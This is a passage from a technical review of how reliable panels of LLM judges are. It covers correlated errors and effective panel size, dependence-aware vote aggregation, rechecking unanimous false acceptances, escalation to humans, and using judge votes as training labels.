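$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr)$$

An average over $n$ independent judges has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

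$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where people in the same household or district tend to give similar answers. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $1/r$.

| Correlation $r$ | 3 judges | 9 judges | 32 judges | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | None |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
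| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.44 between judges on RewardBench's pairs of responses. Nine such judges are worth about two independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.3. The other datasets gave similar results. The last column of the table shows the accuracy that a simulation predicted for judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes.

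| Dataset | $r$ | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets and nearly tied it on the fourth, though finding that judge requires labelled data. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), too, no panel using the median score reliably beat its most accurate candidate judge. Weighting the votes by accuracy or with Dawid–Skene closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and the prediction for independent judges.

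Agreement was still evidence of being right. On MNLI, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and split verdicts 63.1%. But if the judges had erred independently, unanimous verdicts would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time, not 9.1%. Agreement was even weaker evidence on a harder task, predicting the results of real A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a product). *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the outcomes.

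Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their opinions much more independent. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while pairs from the same company averaged 0.44. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation on MNLI from 0.39 to 0.46.

Part of the correlation arises because some items are harder than others for all the judges. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing each item's labels at random from its 100 human labels, and these panels had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective members. The draws were independent within each item, so the whole shortfall comes from some items being more contested than others. A low effective number therefore doesn't prove that judges share a flaw. Differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the accuracy gap on MNLI, but Kohli measured difficulty by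 how much people disagreed. Different items may be hard for models, so the true share could be larger.

### Strong judges and shared mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

| Panel | Error correlation | Effective judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
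| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel of all eleven models had the highest effective number of judges, but the panel of three strong models from different companies was more accurate. The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random variation, not how often the majority is right, and the small models made many mistakes of their own. On a second dataset, on response safety, the strong models had less of an advantage and the panel of eleven was the most accurate.

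Wrong reference labels might explain some of the high correlation among strong judges' errors. Suppose that several judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of items, and that 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Nearly all the judges will be marked wrong on the mislabelled items, which alone produces a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for a panel of small models, whose many real mistakes would mask the effect. Someone should read the items that every strong judge is marked wrong on before concluding that the judges share a weakness.

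Correlated votes also distort comparisons between systems. Ten judges who each compare 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, and a standard significance test that treats these as 1,000 separate observations will overstate the evidence. In 28% of simulated comparisons on one category of RewardBench, this test found a significant difference that disappeared when each pair counted as one observation.

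### Thirty-two judges, measured three ways

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models from ten companies on the three datasets Kohli had used. The number of humans the panel was worth depended on what they wanted it to do.

| Target | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the most common human label | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Matching the spread of human labels | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
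| Variety in how judges differ from people | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The first row uses Kish's formula. The second compares the panel's label shares $\bar{p}$ with the human shares $h$, and asks how many randomly chosen people would come equally close on average. For one item, a group of $m$ people has an expected squared error of $(1-\sum_l h_l^2)/m$, so the panel is worth

$$\nu = \frac{1-\sum_l h_l^2}{\sum_l(\bar{p}_l - h_l)^2}$$

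people. (For a whole dataset, the numerator and denominator are averages over the items.) If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels and the judges split 90%, 10% and 0%, this gives 0.54/0.14, or 3.9 people.

The third row measures whether the judges depart from the human labels in the same direction or in many directions. Li and colleagues calculate how similar each pair of judges' departures are, then replace $r$ in Kish's formula with the average squared similarity, $\bar{q}$. They convert the result into the number of simulated people with the same variety, which changes it very little. Squaring changes it much more. If every pair of the 32 judges had a similarity of 0.4, the original formula would give 2.4 and the squared version 5.4. So part of the gap between the rows comes from the squaring rather than the judges' behaviour. Squaring the correlations between Kohli's right-or-wrong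 errors also raised the MNLI figure, from 2.0 to 3.5.

The first row is relevant to someone who wants a correct verdict, and the second to someone who wants to predict how opinion would divide, for example on whether a comment is offensive. The third row measures variety, which is useful for finding judges that aren't redundant, but a high number there doesn't indicate accuracy because judges can be wrong in many different ways.

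More judges of the same kind would add almost nothing. Li and colleagues extrapolate that even a panel of unlimited size would match the spread of human labels only as well as 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people would on the three datasets.

Choosing different judges helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every replacement of one or two members. On these datasets and a fourth about toxic comments, the best swaps raised variety by 24.8% to 56.0% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The lower-ranked judges helped because the strong ones had been duplicating one another. However, Li and colleagues chose the panels and measured their accuracy on the same items, and 0.1 points is a single item in 1,000. The extra variety is large enough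 that much of it should carry over to new items, but the gain in accuracy may not.

### When two judges' agreement is a bad sign

A different remedy is to keep the panel and model how its votes depend on each other. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. If $v_j$ is judge $j$'s vote (0 or 1) and $y$ is the correct label, then

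$$P(v_1,\dots,v_k \mid y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} v_j + \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}^{(y)} v_i v_j\Bigr)$$

The $h$ terms describe each judge's tendency to vote 1. A positive $W_{ij}$ means judges $i$ and $j$ vote 1 together more often than their separate tendencies would imply, and a negative one means they do so less often. If every $W_{ij}$ is 0, the judges are independent.

In one constructed example, judges 1 and 3 have similar training and nearly always agree, while judge 2 usually disagrees with both. Labels 0 and 1 are equally likely before the judges vote. On one item, judge 1 votes 0 and judges 2 and 3 vote 1.

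| | Chance of these votes if 0 is correct | If 1 is correct | Probability that 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 0.23% | 7.0% | 96.8% |
| With the Ising model | 0.48% | 0.02% | 3.8% |

Judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote 1, and when they do, the correct label is usually 0, so their agreement on 1 is evidence against it. A method that assumes independence draws the opposite conclusion, even if it uses every judge's exact error rates. This example is extreme, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right and this set of votes would occur on about one item in 400. The model probably helps more often by giving two nearly identical judges less than two full votes.

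In tests with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the Ising model correctly labelled the relevance of 90% of search passages, compared with 82% for a weighted vote and 80% for a simple majority. The figures were 79%, 72% and 69% for detecting toxic comments, and 68%, 61% and 60% for detecting faulty summaries. The method learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items without being given the correct labels. The tests compared the model only with voting rules, so they don't show whether it also beats the best single judge.

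The Ising model assumes that all dependence between judges is pairwise and the same for every item. It has a separate $W$ for every pair and label, and the number of pairs grows from 15 with six judges to 496 with 32. Estimates of so many parameters can be unstable. When Kohli used measured correlations to set voting weights, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but fell from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

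### Separating quality from length

Judges may also agree because they all respond to something irrelevant, such as the length of an answer. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, call such an influence a confounder. In simplified form, their model of judge $j$'s score for item $i$ is

$$x_{ij} = a_j q_i + b_j c_i + \text{noise}$$

where $q_i$ is the item's quality, $c_i$ is the confounder, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are how strongly the judge responds to each. Averaging the scores reduces the noise but keeps the confounder.

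CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how strongly two judges are linked after allowing for all the others. It splits this matrix into a sparse part, for direct links between particular judges, and a low-rank part, for hidden factors that influence many judges at once. It then treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges by how strongly their scores reflect it. A second version, for labels and preferences, uses the links to sort the judges into three roughly independent groups and estimates the hidden factors from how the groups' judgments vary together.

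CARE relies on quality being the strongest influence the judges share. If they all respond more to length than to quality, CARE will reward length and may remove quality as the confounder. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which factor CARE treats as quality, which seems essential for any new task.

With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, averaging 17% less error than a simple mean. In ratings of peer reviews, the first confounder it found had a correlation of 0.49 with the review's length. Adding a fake citation to an answer changed CARE's combined score by 0.23 points out of 10, compared with 0.33 for the mean. One of CARE's two versions had the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets with labels or preferences. But the version for numerical scores did worse than a simple mean on three of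 those six, so a user could easily pick the wrong version.

### Panels that accept the same false claim

Shared mistakes matter most when a system acts on agreement without further checks. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied three small judges that accept or reject factual claims from memory. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made them false by changing a number or a name. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with a changed number, compared with the 5.1% expected if their mistakes were independent. For changed names, the figures were 3.1% and 0.2%. These percentages exclude false claims that GPT-4o also failed to spot.

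JuryProbe first runs the panel on claims with known answers. It flags the panel as risky if the judges' mistakes on false claims have an average correlation above 0.15, if all the judges accept a false claim more than 1.5 times as often as independence predicts, and if a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. If it flags a panel, the same judges use a trusted reference text to recheck every claim that the majority accepted. Claims that the majority rejected stay rejected. The table gives the results for numbers, with 150 true and 150 false claims per test.

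| Policy | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Extra judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Recheck when the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Reference for every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Rechecking only disagreements misses unanimous mistakes, which are the most dangerous because no disagreement reveals them. JuryProbe catches them with about half the calls of full checking, but it also loses 42% of the true claims, because it has no way to recover a true claim that the majority rejected from memory. The perfect scores depend on references that directly contradict the altered fact. When a basic search program supplied references for scientific claims, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21.1% to 2.1%, but the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%.

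When its diagnostic flags a panel, JuryProbe does nothing more than recheck every claim the panel accepted. On a constructed set of self-contradictory claims, the diagnostic correctly did not flag the panel, which saved looking up references for 28% of the claims. But on three sets of claims that the researchers had not altered, it flagged the panel in at least eight of the ten tests on each. For short factual claims and small judges like these, always rechecking accepted claims looks like the better default.

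### Reading the other judgments first

Condorcet's argument assumes that each judge votes independently. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. After reading the first judge's verdict, each of the other four adopts it half the time and otherwise keeps its own. Every judge is still right 70% of the time, but the accuracy of the majority verdict falls from about 84% to about 73%.

| | Separate votes | After reading the first verdict |
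|---|---|---|
| Effective judges | 5 | 2.1 |
| Majority is right | 84% | 73% |
| All five agree | 17% | 42% |
| Unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.4% | 13% |

Discussion can make a panel less accurate while making it appear more certain, but it can also help when a judge learns something it can check. If one judge writes that `average([])` raises a ZeroDivisionError, the others can verify the claim by reading the code, and their agreement is then based on the code as much as on the first judge's comment.

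Experiments give some reason for caution about letting judges discuss their verdicts. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tested three-round debates between a judge and a critic, in which GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop in consistency on a test for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. This is only indirect evidence about independence, because the test measured bias and not the correlation between judges' errors. The result fits Lan and colleagues' earlier finding that models are easily swayed by each other's critiques. A system that uses discussion should record each judge's verdict beforehand, so that users can see how much of the final agreement already existed.

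### Measuring independence in written critiques

These measurements come from fixed labels or scores. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended evaluation and code review, and Zhou and Lin limit their conclusions to short claims. The correlation could be lower for free-form critiques, because two judges that are both wrong must give the same verdict when there are only two labels, but can make unrelated complaints in critiques that never add up to a majority. It could also be higher, since work from 2025 cited by Kohli found that even models from different families give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests.

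Kish's formula can still apply to critiques if they are first coded as ones and zeros. For a set of programs with known bugs, each critic gets a 1 for every bug it misses, and the correlation between critics' scores gives the effective number of critics for finding bugs. False complaints need a separate calculation, because critics might overlook different bugs but all repeat the false claim about truncated division. Kohli's estimates stabilized after 200 to 300 items, which suggests that a few hundred known bugs might be enough.

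The result also depends on how accurately the comparison function matches the critics' findings to the reference bugs. Random missed matches lower the correlation, so the critics look more independent than they are. If the function misses the same bug for every critic, perhaps because the reference describes it oddly, the critics seem to share a blind spot that they don't have.

The Ising model and CARE need a vote or score from every judge on every item, which a set of critiques doesn't provide. A system could collect all the complaints and ask each critic to accept or reject each one. But the critics would then be reading each other's judgments, so the system should first record which complaints each critic raised unprompted.

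## When to keep a disagreement, abstain or ask a human

Removing disagreement makes sense when one of the evaluators has made a mistake. But evaluators can also disagree because the question is ambiguous or they apply different standards.

E's complaint about truncation is an error, but whether A or D is right depends on whether the function has to return a result for an empty list. If it does, D is wrong. If the specification rules out empty lists, D is right and A's report is true but irrelevant. Nobody wrote down which applies, so the disagreement reveals a gap in the specification that a vote would hide.

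| Source of disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Whether the division truncates | Running the code |
| Ambiguous question | Whether the function must accept an empty list | A clearer specification |
| Different standards | Whether a rare crash is a reason to reject the code | A decision about priorities |

The votes alone don't identify the source of a disagreement. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses a rule of thumb. If three raters unanimously contradict the model under test, the system treats that model's label as a likely error. If the raters split, it treats the image as ambiguous or difficult, shows the raters each other's reasons, and sends any remaining split to three stronger models. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but three raters can share a mistake, and a split may only mean that one of them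 made a careless error.

Changing the question is more informative. A developer could ask the same evaluators to review `average` again, telling them in some runs that the list is never empty and in others that it may be. If they now agree within each version, the original question was ambiguous. If they accept the same facts and specification but still disagree, they probably have different standards, and more accurate evaluators won't resolve that. Cao and colleagues recommend specifying which attributes a judge should prioritise and how it should resolve trade-offs between them.

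### One right answer or a spread of opinion

An aggregation rule can estimate either the one true label or the distribution of reasonable human judgments. The question "Does `average([])` raise an error?" has a true label, but "Is this comment offensive?" may not, and a website's operators might want to know that 60% of its readers would say yes.

Additional votes affect estimates of the true label and of the spread of opinion differently. Suppose that each judge is independently right 60% of the time and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. If six out of ten judges say yes, "yes" has a 69% probability of being the true label. If 60 out of 100 say yes, the probability is 99.97%, because the majority's lead has grown from two votes to 20. The estimated share of judges who say yes should stay near 60% in both cases, but it is more precise with 100 judges.

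Majority voting and Dawid–Skene therefore suit the first target. For the second, the simplest rule is to report the average of the judges' labels. Giving dissenters less weight may remove the minority opinion the user wants to measure. Even a plain average over models may not estimate human opinion well, since the panel of 32 judges matched the spread of human labels only about as well as two to four people would.

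The word "reasonable" matters too. Human votes include misread instructions and slips, and a system that reproduces the full distribution reproduces those as well.

### How pooled human labels flatter a judge

Benchmarks often combine several people's ratings into one label and measure how well a judge model agrees with it, which can make the judge look better than a person. Suppose a person's rating is the work's quality plus a personal deviation, and the two have equal variance. Two people's ratings then have a correlation of 0.50, but one person's rating has a correlation of 0.65 with the average of six others, because averaging cancels much of the deviation. A judge model exactly as noisy as a person would also score 0.65 against the combined label, which would look better than the 0.50 between two people.

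He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured this effect on three software benchmarks with numerical ratings. For a fairer comparison, they compared each person's ratings with the median of the other people's. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for ratings of how well a commit message (a programmer's note about a change) explains the reason for the change, and of how readable code is. Messages are "contested" if six people's ratings of them differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4.

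| Task | People with each other | Judge with pooled label | Held-out person with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, all | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Commit messages, contested | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Code readability, all | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

In every row, the judge beats the human figure in the first column, but it beats the held-out person only on contested messages, and that difference isn't statistically significant.

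Selecting items on which people disagreed is misleading in a second way, because it guarantees that those people's agreement will be low and so can exaggerate a model's advantage over them. He and colleagues tested this on contested code summaries, where GPT-4-turbo seemed far better than people at judging whether a summary covers the code's content. They put a held-out person in the judge's place and used the other two raters to select the items. That person beat the human baseline by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by 0.26 and 0.30 in the same test.

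Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out person in all nine comparisons, though the gap was sometimes small. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. He and colleagues ran them with prompts written for the older models, so better prompts might help.

They recommend reporting agreement separately for items with high, partial and low human consensus, because disagreement with the human label doesn't always indicate an error. A judge that contradicts a unanimous human panel is probably wrong, but on a contested item its answer may match that of some panel members.

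### Keeping every reading

If several views are reasonable, a system can keep them all. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) propose this for public comments on government rules in *When Models Disagree*. They had four models categorise 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models averaged 93% to 96% accuracy in identifying whether a comment supported the rule. But when each model named the comment's main argument in a word or two, all four answers fell in the same semantic cluster for only 1.4% of comments. Having the models choose from an expert list of 17 categories raised this to 29.9%.

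Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses the disagreement without resolving it. They would keep each model's reading under the model's name and let a human reviewer decide how to organise the comments. In a test, one person labelled 40 comments and then saw the models' labels. The person changed 21 of the 40 labels, 12 to a theme from the models' original labels and nine to a new theme. After reading a passage that a model had quoted, for example, the person broadened "improves health of less-affluent people" to "improves population health outcomes". The test shows that other readings can influence a reviewer, but it didn't measure whether the new labels were better.

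One objection to keeping disagreements is that it moves the work to reviewers. Checking every comment on which the models differed would mean reading 1,242 of the 1,260 comments with the open question and 883 with the expert list. Many of the differences would hardly be worth the reviewers' time. For example, one model labelled a convenience-store worker's comment "small store burden" and another labelled it "small business impact".

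Keeping every reading can also preserve errors. With the expert list, the models' themes matched the researchers' labels for only 41% to 70% of comments. Some mismatches may be defensible, since the researchers' labels are also just one reading. But if a model misses the main argument of most comments, its labels are unlikely to all be legitimate alternatives, and listing them beside the others gives its mistakes the same standing as minority views.

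It seems better to remove claims that a test refutes, merge readings that mean the same thing, and show the reader only what remains. For the five reviews of `average`, this would remove E's complaint and leave only the question of whether a caller can pass an empty list.

### Accept, abstain or escalate

A system that has to act on a judgment can accept the panel's verdict, abstain by returning no verdict, or escalate the case to a stronger model or a person. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system accepts a verdict, and risk is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

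Suppose five judges vote on 100 pieces of work. They are unanimous on 50 and wrong on two of those. They split four to one on 30, and the majority is wrong on six. They split three to two on the other 20, and the majority is wrong on eight.

| Accept the majority verdict if | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| At least three judges agree | 100% | 16% |
| At least four judges agree | 80% | 10% |
| All five judges agree | 50% | 4% |

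The second row's 10% risk is misleading for someone deciding whether to lower the threshold from five votes to four, because it includes the unanimous verdicts. Of the 30 verdicts that the lower threshold adds, 20% are wrong.

Whether those 30 should go to a person depends on the costs. Let $r$ be the probability that the panel is wrong about a case, $e$ the probability that the person would be wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong verdict and $h$ the cost of a review. Escalating is worthwhile if

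$$(r - e)L > h$$

If a wrong verdict costs \$100, a review costs \$10 and the person is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold for $r$ is 15%. The system should then accept unanimous verdicts and escalate the others. But the person may struggle with the cases that split the panel. If the person is wrong on 35% of the three-to-two cases, a review reduces the expected loss by only \$5, which is less than its \$10 cost. And if the evaluators split because they apply different standards, asking one person just adds another opinion. Abstaining or reporting the split may then be more honest.

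*Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes how to set a threshold with a guarantee. A judge returns a verdict only when its confidence $c(x)$ is at least $\lambda$, and the method chooses $\lambda$ so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P\bigl(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk the user will tolerate. Cases below the threshold can pass to another judge model with its own threshold. The guarantee covers agreement with the majority of human annotators, and that majority can be wrong. It is also an average over all accepted cases, so the risk for one kind of work can be much higher.

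Strict guarantees also need many labelled cases. Even if a judge makes no mistakes in a random sample, it takes 29 cases to show with 95% confidence that its risk is below 10%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

Even a better disagreement score may raise accuracy on the accepted answers only slightly, as Hamidieh and colleagues found. No threshold on disagreement can detect the unanimous mistakes that JuryProbe rechecks.

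### What unanimity gains and costs

Requiring every judge to approve is the strictest voting rule. *Vibe Coding on Trial* tested it on SQL database queries. Fifteen open models each wrote queries for 82 requests about an online shop. A query counted as correct if its results matched those of a human-written query on ten test databases. The six best models then judged the 492 queries they had written, in every possible jury of one to six members.

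Single judges varied widely. Some accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best juries of two or three still accepted nearly all the correct queries, and somewhat fewer of the incorrect ones. Juries of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also rejected many more correct ones. A jury accepts a query only if every member does, so adding a member can never increase the number of queries accepted, whether correct or incorrect.

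The choice of members mattered as well as their number. Juries that included the two strongest models were often among the best of their size, and adding weaker judges tended to make a jury worse. The best jury overall wasn't always the best for queries from a particular model, so a team that uses one model to write its queries should test the jury on that model's output. Those results will be noisy for the strongest models because they wrote few incorrect queries.

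Requiring judges to be unanimous can't catch mistakes they all make. Suppose that 80% of queries are correct and that each judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. The table compares independent judges with judges who all accept the same 10% of the incorrect queries and are otherwise independent.

| Jury size | Coverage, independent | Risk, independent | Coverage, shared mistakes | Risk, shared mistakes |
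|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 9.5% | 84% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 1.8% | 71% | 3.7% |
| 6 | 59% | 0.1% | 61% | 3.3% |

When judges share mistakes, going from three judges to six rejects many more correct queries but hardly reduces the risk. A test run on a small database would probably be a better use of the money than three more judges.

### How tests of escalation can mislead

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested semantic entropy as a signal for sending a question from a small model to a larger one. The tests used short answers to mathematics problems, but the signal's pitfalls also apply to panels of evaluators.

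On artificial arithmetic problems, the entropy of ten samples predicted the small model's mistakes with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.87 in two runs, but a rule that only counts the digits and operations in the question scored 0.84 and 0.83 without running a model. On GSM8K, entropy scored 0.87 and a measure of difficulty only 0.65, so the samples did add information there. A similar check for evaluators would be whether their disagreement predicts mistakes better than the length of the work being judged does.

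Predicting that the small model is wrong is easier than predicting that the larger one will fix the mistake, because the larger model may fail too. On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.87 for the first prediction and 0.73 for the second. The table shows the accuracy on 250 of these problems when the questions with the highest entropy went to the larger model.

| Share escalated | Accuracy | Accuracy with a random choice |
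|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 37% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| 56% | 52.8% | 43.5% |
| 89% | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| 100% | 48.4% | 48.4% |

Escalating 56% of the questions was better than escalating all of them, because the larger model sometimes got a question wrong that the small one had answered correctly. Perfect choices about which questions to escalate would have reached 57.2%. On the artificial problems, even perfect choices would have gained only about two points over always using the larger model, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from any signal. The 48.4% is low for a 12-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. Pishehvar and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short, so a higher limit might change the results.

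Sampling a small model repeatedly to decide which questions to escalate can cost more than it saves. If a system draws $k$ samples per question from the small model and escalates a share $r$ of the questions to a larger one, it is cheaper than always using the larger model only if one response from the larger model costs more than $k/(1-r)$ times as much as one from the small model. For ten samples and 56% escalation, this threshold is about 23 times, but the larger model was only about 12 times the size. If cost is proportional to size, the system would have cost 39% more than using the larger model for everything. With five samples, it could be slightly cheaper at equal or better accuracy.

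Small tests are also unreliable. One AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63, measured on 15 questions, fell to between 0.50 and 0.53 on 100.

### When the result becomes a training label

Developers often use evaluators' verdicts to train another model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that the preference data behind reward models is noisy and often based on judge models. If three of five judges call a piece of code flawed, developers can use the result in four common ways.

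| Treatment | Training target | What the model learns from many such cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | "Flawed" | To predict "flawed" with near certainty |
| Soft label | 60% "flawed", 40% "correct" | To predict "flawed" with a probability of 60% |
| Weighted example | "Flawed", with less influence on training | The same as with a hard label, but more slowly |
| Dropped example | None | Nothing |

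Training with soft labels minimises

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of votes for label $c$ and $q_c$ is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is smallest when the two are equal. Another option is to draw a new hard label from the votes in each pass through the data, so that the code is "flawed" in about 60% of passes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) points out that this minimises the same loss on average.

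Soft labels are suited to cases where opinions vary. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on human votes from three datasets. Soft labels gave accuracy at least as high as hard labels and reduced the predictions' KL divergence from the human distribution by 32%. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), soft labels raised recall on the arguments that annotators disputed most from 0.61 to 0.71, although the training objective also changed.

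Votes from models differ from human votes because a 60–40 split between models may reflect errors instead of opinions. In *Embracing Diversity*, Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025) compared hard and soft labels from people and models. Three people and three small models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Olmo 7B) labelled the positions that web documents took on controversial topics. The researchers then trained two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on each set of labels.

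| Source of labels | Classifier | F1, hard | F1, soft | Average confidence, hard | Average confidence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | BERT | 33.8 | 46.8 | 40% | 46% |
| People | RoBERTa | 57.2 | 61.9 | 57% | 49% |
| Models | BERT | 19.0 | 19.1 | 61% | 30% |
| Models | RoBERTa | 19.1 | 19.1 | 60% | 30% |

Soft labels helped when they came from human votes but made almost no difference to F1 when they came from model votes. The scores in the last two rows are what a classifier gets by giving nearly every document the same label, so these classifiers had learned little except which label was most common. Soft labels halved their confidence, leaving it too low for their 62% accuracy. The study also removed every document without a majority label, which are the cases where soft labels should matter most. The study is therefore weak evidence against soft labels from models, but it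 does show that soft labels can't make up for poor votes.

Dropping doubtful examples can work if the filter is good. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) compared two filters for labels from a language model. On the Manifestos dataset, a classifier reached 71.1% accuracy with a filter based on entropy, 81.6% with one based on the consistency of repeated labels, and 83.6% with correct labels. But the consistency filter required labelling everything five times, which costs five times as much. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a weak model's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct. A stronger model trained only on those labels often did as well as one trained on true labels. Part of the benefit came from selecting easier examples, so a model trained this way may see few of the difficult cases that evaluators most need to handle.

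*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) found that a simple ensemble of several weak models doesn't necessarily outperform the best single one as a source of labels. *EnsemW2S* (2025) weights the votes by accuracy, but Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that accuracy can be the wrong basis for the weights, because it doesn't show which errors the trained model will pick up. Suppose one evaluator makes random mistakes and another condemns all code that contains a division. The trained model will mostly average out the random mistakes but learn the false rule, though the two evaluators may be equally accurate. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two groups of weak models have the same average squared error of 5, but the trained model's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. They also show that some correct labels are necessary, because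 disagreement can't reveal a shared error. Their proofs cover linear models and their experiments use synthetic data.

Written critiques can't be averaged, so they have no soft version. The nearest equivalent is to draw one of the original reviews at random in each training pass. The training data would then keep G's complaint about generators, but also E's refuted complaint about truncation, so someone should remove the refuted claims first.
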